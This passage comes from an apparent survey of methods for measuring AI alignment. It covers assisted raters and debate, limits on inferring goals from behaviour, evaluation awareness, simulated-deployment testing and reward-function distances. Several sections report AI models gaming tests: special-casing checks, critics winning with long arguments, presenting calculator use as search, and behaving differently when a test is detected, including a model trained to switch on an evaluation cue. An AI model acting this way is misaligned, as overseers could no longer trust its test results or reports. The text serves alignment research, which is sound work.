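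With AI judges, the results depend on how the judge and critic are paired. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, added a critic to help a weaker model judge a stronger model's code and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers, the kind of error that inflates approval, fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a cooperative variant of debate that reduces a disagreement to simpler points the judge can verify, and reports that it improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

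Training a model against an assisted judge is a harder test of the assistance. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the difference. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. But this worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic learned to win nearly every debate by writing long arguments, which the judge favoured.

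Assistance narrows the gap, sometimes by a lot. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court decisions, assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its good recommendations than they lost by following bad ones. But nobody has shown that assistance closes the gap when the assistant is wrong, which is the case an alignment measurement most needs to cover. Anyone who reports approval by assisted raters should therefore also report the raters' false positive rate, both overall and separately for the items on which the assistant erred.

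### Where approval is still good evidence

If the target is what a person likes, their approval is close to the target itself. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about human preferences. A user's rating is good evidence of whether a reply was pleasant to read or in the tone they asked for, but weaker evidence of whether they will be glad of the advice in a year.

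Approval also works when raters have enough time and knowledge to check the output. In those cases, people may even do better than the AI. On the 280 sentences where Jain and colleagues' checker was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker.

A rating is more informative if the model has not been trained to obtain it. In Gao and colleagues' curves, the proxy and gold scores rise together at first and diverge only under heavier optimisation. Ratings from a group whose judgements were never used in training are therefore more reliable. However, the model in Wen and colleagues' study still misled raters who were new to it, because their judgements contained the same errors as its reward.

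Disapproval tends to be more informative than approval. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in the GPT-4o case a few testers' vague unease was a better guide than the users' favourable reaction.

Where none of these conditions clearly holds, an evaluator can still correct the approval score using raters' error rates on questions with known answers. If A is the share of all outputs that raters approve, t the share of right outputs they approve and f the share of wrong outputs they approve, then the share of outputs that are right is (A − f)/(t − f). In the example with 100 questions, approval after training was 70%. With the old rates of 80% and 40%, the formula gives 75% correct. With the new false positive rate of 60%, it gives the true figure, 50%. The rates must therefore come from the current version of the model and from tasks like those under test. The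 correction also becomes less precise as the raters get worse. An error of one point in the approval score shifts the estimate by 2.5 points with the old rates and by 5 points with the new ones. When raters approve wrong outputs as often as right ones, t − f is zero and no estimate is possible.

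## Working out what behaviour alone can and cannot show

Even if raters had perfect judgement, an evaluator could not always tell from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to do. Suppose a firm gives the coding agent 3,000 repair jobs, a script compares every result with the tariff table, and the agent never special-cases a test. The agent may be trying to write working code, or it may just be trying to pass checks. Because the firm checks everything, both aims would produce the same record, and the difference would appear only on jobs that nobody checks.

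A hypothesis is identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, single it out from its rivals. An agent's goal is often not identifiable from its behaviour, and researchers had worked out much of the reason before anyone was testing chatbots.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in one of the first papers on the method that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour.

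*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of to get the coin. Both goals explain every run an observer could watch. A reward of zero for everything also explains every run, because it makes all actions equally good.

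Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling all the rewards or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the agent's preferences. Other ambiguity can be resolved by changing the environment. For example, an observer can move the coin to the left and see which way the agent runs. In general, watching an agent in enough different environments resolves this kind of ambiguity, provided that the agent acts optimally in all of them.

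### When the agent may be making mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that condition. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all the agent's foresight, laziness and bias, turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. An observer who knows only π has one equation with two unknowns.

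Suppose the coding agent special-cases the tests when it can see them and writes a proper function when it can't. Each row of this table gives a complete explanation of that behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for special-casing visible tests and for honest work when tests are hidden, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | The same numbers with minus signs |
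| Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Capable, but gives in to a shortcut when it sees one | 1 for correct prices, 0 for wrong ones |

We might describe a colleague as an agent that gives in to shortcuts. The other three descriptions are "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function, which Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct for any policy. They also prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner is allowed to ignore the reward. Further observation does not help, since they already assume that the observer can predict every action.

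They use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to quantify the loss this ignorance can cause. Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one, V\*(R) − V^π(R). For any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible in that environment. For a single choice between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected loss of at most 1, and no other way of choosing guarantees a lower one.

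Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate ones, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Since a planner and a reward function together produce the policy, no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because they consist of the policy and a few extra instructions. A sensible description of a person is longer because it has to set out the person's biases separately from their wishes. Reversing the signs in both halves of a sensible pair also gives another pair of about the same length with the opposite goals.

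This argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore offer only a semi-formal version, for "reasonable" languages. Assumptions about what counts as a mistake cannot come from observation, though people make them about each other all the time and often agree.

The result matters less to evaluators when the claim under test is about conduct, because all four rows of the table predict the same actions. Anyone who knew the agent's whole policy could work out how often it special-cases without choosing between the rows. But nobody knows the whole policy of a language model. Evaluators see only a sample of its behaviour, so they rely on some idea of its goals to predict what it will do on tasks they haven't tried.

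### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the question of identifiability to tests of language models. The argument uses four definitions.

- An *evaluation regime*, E, is a finite test procedure such as a benchmark. It exposes only some of the possible interactions with the model.
- An *evaluation signal*, Z, is any information available to the model that is correlated with the regime. It may be a sentence announcing a test, or just the way the questions are laid out.
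- Two hypotheses about the model are *behaviourally equivalent* under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. A hypothesis here covers how the model behaves in all interactions, including those outside the test.
- The *indistinguishability set* contains every hypothesis that is behaviourally equivalent to the true one.

On this account, a model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on the signal, even if it doesn't recognise anything. The definition covers both a model that can only handle a familiar question format and one that hides its misconduct from testers, because their test results can look identical.

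The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite part of the possible interactions, that behaviour depends on the signal in some of the hypotheses under consideration, and that at least two hypotheses agree on everything tested but differ elsewhere. No behavioural test using that regime can then determine which of those hypotheses is true.

The proof starts from the probability of a test transcript, which is the evaluator's probability of asking each question multiplied by the model's probability of giving each answer. The questions have the same probabilities under both hypotheses. So do the answers, because the hypotheses agree on everything tested. Every transcript, and every score calculated from it, therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, however many times the test is run.

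The proof is so short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two such hypotheses exist. The same proof would hold for a model that received no signal and merely behaved differently on untested questions. Großmann cites a similar 2026 result by Agarwal, that finite observations cannot in general certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. An evaluator needs to know whether a hypothesis of this kind, in which the model behaves badly, is realistic for the model being tested. The signal makes it more realistic because it gives a model a way to misbehave only in real use.

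Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the safe bridge. In simulated deployment, they appear half the time. One version of the agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the careful version failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taking version 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

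In a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B to answer with one harmless label when a system message announced an evaluation and with another when it announced deployment. On new prompts with the same two system messages, the model chose the right label 100% of the time. An evaluator who always used the evaluation message would have seen the model refuse every request.

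When the messages were paraphrased, the model chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). It gave no valid label in two thirds of the cases. In 959 of the remaining 960, it chose the evaluation label, even though half of the messages announced deployment.

Santos-Grueiro reads the drop as a further sign that test results are fragile. The drop also means that this switch was crude, and testers who varied their wording would have noticed that something was wrong. Santos-Grueiro put the switch there on purpose, so the demonstration shows that such models can exist and are easy to make, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

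### What a clean record is worth

Tests can still refute a claim of alignment. If the firm's script finds one special-cased job, the claim that the agent never special-cases is false, whatever its goals. Santos-Grueiro makes the same point, and does not claim that testing is useless or that a well-behaved model must be deceiving its testers.

Passing tests also puts an upper limit on how often a model is likely to misbehave in the situations they cover. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. If a model passes 3,000 such tests without a failure, its failure rate is therefore at most about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

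A limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows 10,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering that to ten failures, or one in a million, would take three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the original 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

The tests also have to be independent. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks 30 times each has 3,000 results, but if the task largely determines whether the agent cheats, the effective sample size is closer to 100 and the limit is about 3%.

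Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. If they resemble only 90% of the jobs the agent will get, the agent could fail all the others, and the upper limit on its overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. If the agent can tell tests from real jobs and behaves well only in tests, passing every test sets no limit on its failure rate in real use.

### How often models recognise a test

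Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for several different measurements. One is whether a model can recognise a test when asked to. Another is whether it mentions testing unprompted in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports OpenAI's results for both measurements on GPT-5.2. The last column covers any reasoning about the oversight process.

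| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. It could identify every one of the reward hacking tests when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. The lack of any mention of testing in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model can't recognise a test.

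The frequency of such remarks has risen and fallen. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says they first appeared spontaneously with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, in 1 or 2% of cases, and later rose to 20.6%. In March 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, reported that reasoning about being tested had increased during training aimed at capabilities. But Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found explicit awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or just write about them less.

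Examining the model's internal activity avoids this uncertainty. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, an investigator examines the internal activity behind each transcript, and a judge then scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that it did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and the post criticises this omission.

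Neo Research found that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

### What recognition does to behaviour

Some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the addition of one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered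 one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Großmann cites firmer evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who found that models refuse harmful prompts on safety benchmarks more often after training on texts that describe how evaluations work.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the other direction. It compares six models on long tasks in which the agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite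 direction.

These results may be compatible. The line that stopped Fable 5.2 from cheating announced a test but also hinted that the test was about agent behaviour. If a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a test is for, a recognisable test can make the model look better or worse than it is, so always lowering the score would not correct the error. Evaluators would have to compare each model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as OpenAI says it is starting to do.

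### Making tests resemble real use

Santos-Grueiro derives a formula that shows why realistic tests help. Let I be the mutual information between the signal and the regime, which is how much the signal reveals, on average, about whether the model is being tested. If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I). When I is 0.005 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. When the signal gives the test away completely, I is about 0.69 nats and the formula no longer limits the difference.

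A test that gave the model no sign of being a test would therefore rule out behaviour that depends on being tested. But to keep the difference in behaviour between testing and deployment below one in a thousand, *I*, the information the model has about whether it is being tested, would have to be less than half a millionth of a nat. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm so small a figure, so making tests more realistic can reduce this worry but probably not remove it. Other remedies are to change what the model believes about its situation or to suppress its awareness of being tested by intervening on its internals.

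The most thoroughly checked attempt at realistic testing is OpenAI's simulated deployment. Williams and colleagues took recent conversations between users and an older model, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write its own. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders then counted how often each known kind occurred. After the release, the same graders repeated the count on real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

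The method did well at making tests hard to recognise. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. Across this and earlier releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically have led to a forecast of about 15 or 7. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half and a comparison was possible, simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times. Prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to fail predicted it correctly 7 times.

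On the researchers' main statistical measure, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. That assumption was often nearly right, but the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by half or more.

Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They calculate that with a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

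The same graders scored both the forecast and the outcome, so good agreement means the replay predicts what the graders will flag. If they overlook a kind of misconduct, they overlook it both times, and the forecast will look accurate.

Agents' sessions are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing, and running an untested model on live systems would be reckless. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same work and was asked to pick the real one. At first, it mistakenly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original code, the record of the original session, past tool responses and read-only access to online services, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

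Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

OpenAI says the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which could still mean up to 50 cases in ten million messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it, so testers still need to use prompts designed to provoke such failures.

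Old conversations also can't show what people will do with new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company suspended access to the model and built new tests from those failures.

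## Comparing an agent's reward function with the intended one

People can sometimes write the alignment target as a reward function. Alignment then has an exact definition, and an evaluator can calculate how far an agent falls short of it. Researchers have done this mostly in small simulated worlds, such as a grid in which an agent walks to a goal, because they can list everything that might happen there.

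### Alignment as lost value

The standard description of such a world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy π from a state s, written V^π(s), is the average discounted total reward from starting in s and following π. For the coding agent, a state would be the contents of all the files plus the conversation so far, and an action would be an edit or a command.

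Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define alignment in these terms. Let R be the human's reward function and V\*(s) the most value, by R, that any policy could collect from state s. A policy π is ε-value aligned if

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

If ε is zero, the agent is exactly aligned. The definition is strict because it applies to every state. An agent that loses nothing from 999 states but 100 points from one it hardly ever visits is not 1-value aligned, even if its average loss is tiny.

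The definition covers only conduct, so an agent that always collects the full human reward is aligned whatever its goal. But checking conduct in every state is usually impossible, and Brown and colleagues wanted a short set of questions, like a driving test, that separates aligned agents from misaligned ones. They therefore assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it has its own reward function R′ and takes only actions that are optimal under R′. Anyone who knows R′ can then work out what the agent will do in untested states.

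### Which reward functions are safe

Even if the human's best policy is optimal under the agent's reward function, the agent may not follow it, because other policies may be optimal too. If the reward is zero for everything, every policy is optimal and the agent could do anything. The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Suppose the human wants the agent to walk round a lake, but the agent's reward function gives the same total for walking and swimming. Both are then optimal, so the agent may swim.

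Every policy that is optimal under the agent's reward function, R′, must also be optimal under the intended one, R. Brown and colleagues call the set of reward functions that meet this condition the aligned reward set.

To test whether R′ is in the set, they assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. In one of their grids, the human's weights are 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each water cell. The tester takes a state, an action a that is best for the human and an action b that is worse. For each action, the tester calculates the discounted total of each feature the agent would meet if it took that action and then followed the human's best policy. The tester then subtracts b's totals from a's, multiplies each difference by the agent's weight for that feature and adds the results. If the sum is above zero for every state and every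 such pair of actions, R′ is in the aligned reward set. A sum of zero fails the test, which excludes the all-zero reward and the indifferent swimmer.

Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the tester can delete them. In the grid with the water, two comparisons between routes are enough to verify any rational agent. To pass, the agent must prefer going to the goal over wandering through more ordinary cells, and prefer ordinary cells over water.

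### What the tester has to be able to ask

Brown and colleagues prove that four kinds of question allow exact verification under these assumptions. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

| The tester asks for | Questions needed | How the answers are used |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reward weights | 1 | Put them into the inequalities |
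| Its reward in chosen states | At most k | Solve for the weights |
| The value it assigns to states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | Subtract the discounted value of what follows to get the reward, then solve for the weights |
| Its preference between two courses of events | Grows with the logarithm of the precision wanted | Each answer gives one inequality |

The theorem assumes that the answers are true. This is reasonable if the reward function is a file the tester can open, but less so if the agent reports its own preferences and has something to gain from passing.

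A tester cannot verify an agent exactly just by watching its actions. The proof considers an agent that picks actions at random. If half the actions in each tested state are correct, this agent passes a 20-question test about once in a million attempts. Adding questions lowers that chance but never to zero, so no finite number of observed actions can rule the agent out with certainty. A tester who can read the probability of every action in every state avoids this problem, at least when there are few enough states to check them all.

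Testers may only be able to see an agent's actions, so Brown and colleagues also tried three shortcuts for choosing the states in which to ask the agent what it would do. They tested these on random grids, using agents with random reward functions. Asking for weights or for preferences between routes caught every misaligned agent. The first shortcut, borrowed from machine teaching, picks the most informative routes and was nearly perfect. The second used only the states behind the non-redundant inequalities, which required fewer questions but let more misaligned agents pass. The third selected every state where the choice of action mattered a lot. This produced many redundant questions, and the tests grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function stayed equally simple.

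These experiments assume that the human can write down R. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues instead estimated the human's reward from choices between pairs of drives. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. When the researchers made the choices themselves, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of reward functions balanced so that guessing would give about 50%.

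Even the 72% is hard to interpret. To decide whether a reward function was aligned, the researchers looked at one drive that was optimal under it and judged whether the drive looked reasonable. They admit that this check doesn't cover situations a reasonable drive never gets into. It also reintroduces human approval as the standard of correctness, so the pilot is not evidence that the method works without human approval.

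### Two environments that cover all the others

Brown and colleagues proved that a tester who can build any test worlds can verify ε-value alignment with two of them. The result covers every world that has the same states and the same human reward for each state, even if the actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting states differ.

To build the test worlds, the tester first rescales the human's reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst, where it then remains. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the human and the tester allows an error of 0.05. The agent should stay in the test world where the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best state, and gamble in the one where it offers 65%. An agent that does both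 must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65.

If the agent passes in every state, its rescaled reward is always within 0.05 of the human's. Brown and colleagues show that an error of at most ε(1 − γ)/2 per state can never reduce the total reward by more than ε. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 therefore limits the loss to 1, out of a maximum possible total of 10. Agents that pass are aligned, but some that fail may also have a loss within ε.

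The theorem needs only two test worlds, but the tester must see the agent's whole policy in each, which means about two million choices if there are a million states. The tester must also know the human's reward for every state, and the agent must follow the same reward function in the test worlds as everywhere else. This last assumption excludes agents that behave differently when they recognise a test, and the theorem avoids the limits on behavioural evidence only because it excludes the agents that cause them.

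### Why subtracting the numbers misleads

Brown and colleagues' exact test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Evaluators often want to know how far a reward function is from the intended one, for instance to choose between two reward models before training on either.

A common method is to train an agent on the learned reward and measure how well it does on the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the agent may do badly because of a fault in training rather than in the reward, and may do well even when the reward is wrong. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

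Comparing the reward functions directly avoids the training run, but the most obvious measure, the square root of the summed squared differences, can be smaller for a reward function that leads to worse choices. Suppose an agent chooses once between three actions that are worth 10, 4 and 0 to the human. A learned reward of 20, 8 and 0 doubles every number, so it leads to the same choice, yet its distance from the human's reward is 10.8. A learned reward of 5, 4 and 6 is closer, at 7.8, but makes the agent pick the action that is worth nothing to the human.

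*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the direct distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing which policies it favours. If all the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are very close together, even though they favour opposite policies.

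### Building a better distance

STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison". A STARC metric first removes the differences between reward functions that have no effect on how they rank policies, and then measures what is left. There are three kinds of harmless difference:

- *Scale.* All rewards are multiplied by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping.* The agent gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving, adjusted for the discount. Over a whole run, this changes every policy's total from a given starting state by the same amount.
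- *Redistribution over next states.* If an action leads to rain or sunshine with equal probability, paying 2 for rain and 0 for sunshine is worth the same, on average, as paying 1 for either.

Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in these ways. The metric therefore takes three steps.

1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each reward function by a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. One option is the member of the group whose numbers are smallest overall.
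2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its length, which removes scale. A reward function that has become zero everywhere stays at zero.
3. *Measure.* Take the distance between the two results.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version that halves the final distance, so the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones.

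With a single choice between three actions, canonicalising means subtracting the average. The human's rewards of 10, 4 and 0 average 4.67, so they become 5.33, −0.67 and −4.67. The length of this list is the square root of the summed squares, 7.12, and dividing by it gives 0.75, −0.09 and −0.66. Learned rewards of 20, 8 and 0 give the same three numbers, so their distance from the human's is 0. Learned rewards of 10, 4 and 12 become 0.23, −0.79 and 0.57. The difference between this list and the human's has a length of 1.50, and the distance is half of that, 0.75.

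| Learned reward | Plain distance | STARC distance | Action chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 8, 0 | 10.8 | 0 | First | 0 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 5.0 | 0.27 | First | 0 |
| 10, 4, 12 | 12.0 | 0.75 | Third | 10 |
| 5, 4, 6 | 7.8 | 0.84 | Third | 10 |

The learned reward function assigns 10, 4 and 12 to the three actions. The first two values are correct, but the third is too high, so the agent chooses the third action, which is the worst of the three under the intended reward.

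### What a distance guarantees

In the second row of the table, the distance is 0.27 even though the agent chooses correctly. The distance also reflects the comparisons made during training, which matter because training does not always reach the best policy. Suppose the agent currently takes the first action 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time. This is worth 9 to the human and 9 by the learned reward. Always taking the second action is also worth 9 by the learned reward, so training could move the agent there with no drop in learned reward, while the value to the human would fall from 9 to 4.

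Skalse and colleagues prove a bound that covers every such move. Let J(π) be the average total that policy π collects by the human's reward, and d the STARC distance. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d,

where max J and min J are the best and worst totals possible, and U is a constant that does not depend on the two reward functions. They also prove a lower bound of the same form. For a smaller constant L, there is always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (max J − min J) × d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC metric only within constant factors.

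The theorem establishes that U and L exist but does not establish that they are close to 1, so a reported distance of 0.1 does not mean that the agent loses at most 10% of the value. An evaluator who wants such a figure has to work out the constant for the specific environment.

Gleave and colleagues had earlier proposed a distance called EPIC, which removes scale and potential shaping but not redistribution. It takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised reward functions over a chosen sample of transitions (moves from one state to the next) and calculates √((1 − ρ)/2). Their guarantee is that an agent optimal for the learned reward R′ loses at most

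16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards and K, which is at least 1, is larger when the sample neglects transitions that the agents will make. Even if K is 1, the agent could never lose more than 2‖R‖/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only for distances below one eighth.

Skalse and colleagues have two objections to EPIC. First, its upper bound on regret depends on the size of the individual rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same total. An agent could then do almost as badly as the worst policy and stay well within the bound. Second, EPIC assigns a positive distance to some pairs of reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment, so it gives no lower bound on regret.

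Gleave and colleagues knew that they had no lower bound on regret and argued that no distance could give one for all environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well and the regret is zero, however much the reward functions differ. STARC metrics avoid this problem because they are calculated for one environment. The evaluator therefore has to be able to sample from that environment, and a distance measured there may not hold in another. EPIC can be calculated without knowing how the agent's actions will change the world, which is useful when nobody yet knows where the agent will work.

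*STARC* compares the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds with 32 states and four actions, where every quantity can be computed exactly. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. DARD, a distance that takes some account of how the environment behaves, reached 0.782. A STARC metric built with the same kind of norm reached 0.856, and one with a different norm reached 0.873. In a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples, a reward function equivalent to the true one came out at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although its distance should have been 0. The others followed in the expected order, from 1.26 for a similar reward to 1.71 for the exact opposite, so an evaluator could have trusted the ranking but not the values.

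### The transitions nobody sampled

All these distances depend on which situations the evaluator includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show how much this choice matters. In their task, an agent has to move round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

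| Sample of transitions | EPIC distance of Mirage | EPIC distance of a reward learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| An expert's routes | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.057 |

Random movement rarely reaches the spot, and an expert has no reason to go there, so on either sample alone Mirage looks much better than the reward function learned from preferences. Its fault showed only in the mixed sample, where the agent often gets past the wall and then strays. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, while those trained on the learned reward function scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward.

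A wider sample can also make the comparison less reliable. EPIC averages over combinations of states that may be impossible in practice, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which introduced DARD, objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related case in which the evaluator has sampled few transitions. If a system will later be optimised hard, the sample should at least include the states a trained agent reaches, because optimisation steers the agent towards errors in the reward.

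The evaluator also has to obtain the human's reward function. Skalse and Abate show that if the evaluator infers it from behaviour, a slight mistake about how people's choices relate to their wishes can produce a very large error. Such mistakes are common. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment, notes that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, although psychologists and economists have long found otherwise. Measuring an agent's distance from the human's reward function very precisely is of little use if that function is badly estimated, so this approach works best when people can state the reward directly, as with the shipping prices.

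### Scoring rules instead of agents

Organisations often control agents through rules, and *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) proposes a score for how well such rules serve the values behind them. A value such as safety assigns each move from one state to another a number between −1 and 1 for how much better or worse the new state is. A rule, which the paper calls a "norm", changes which moves can happen. The rule's degree of alignment with the value is the average of these numbers over the moves in each possible path, averaged again over all the paths.

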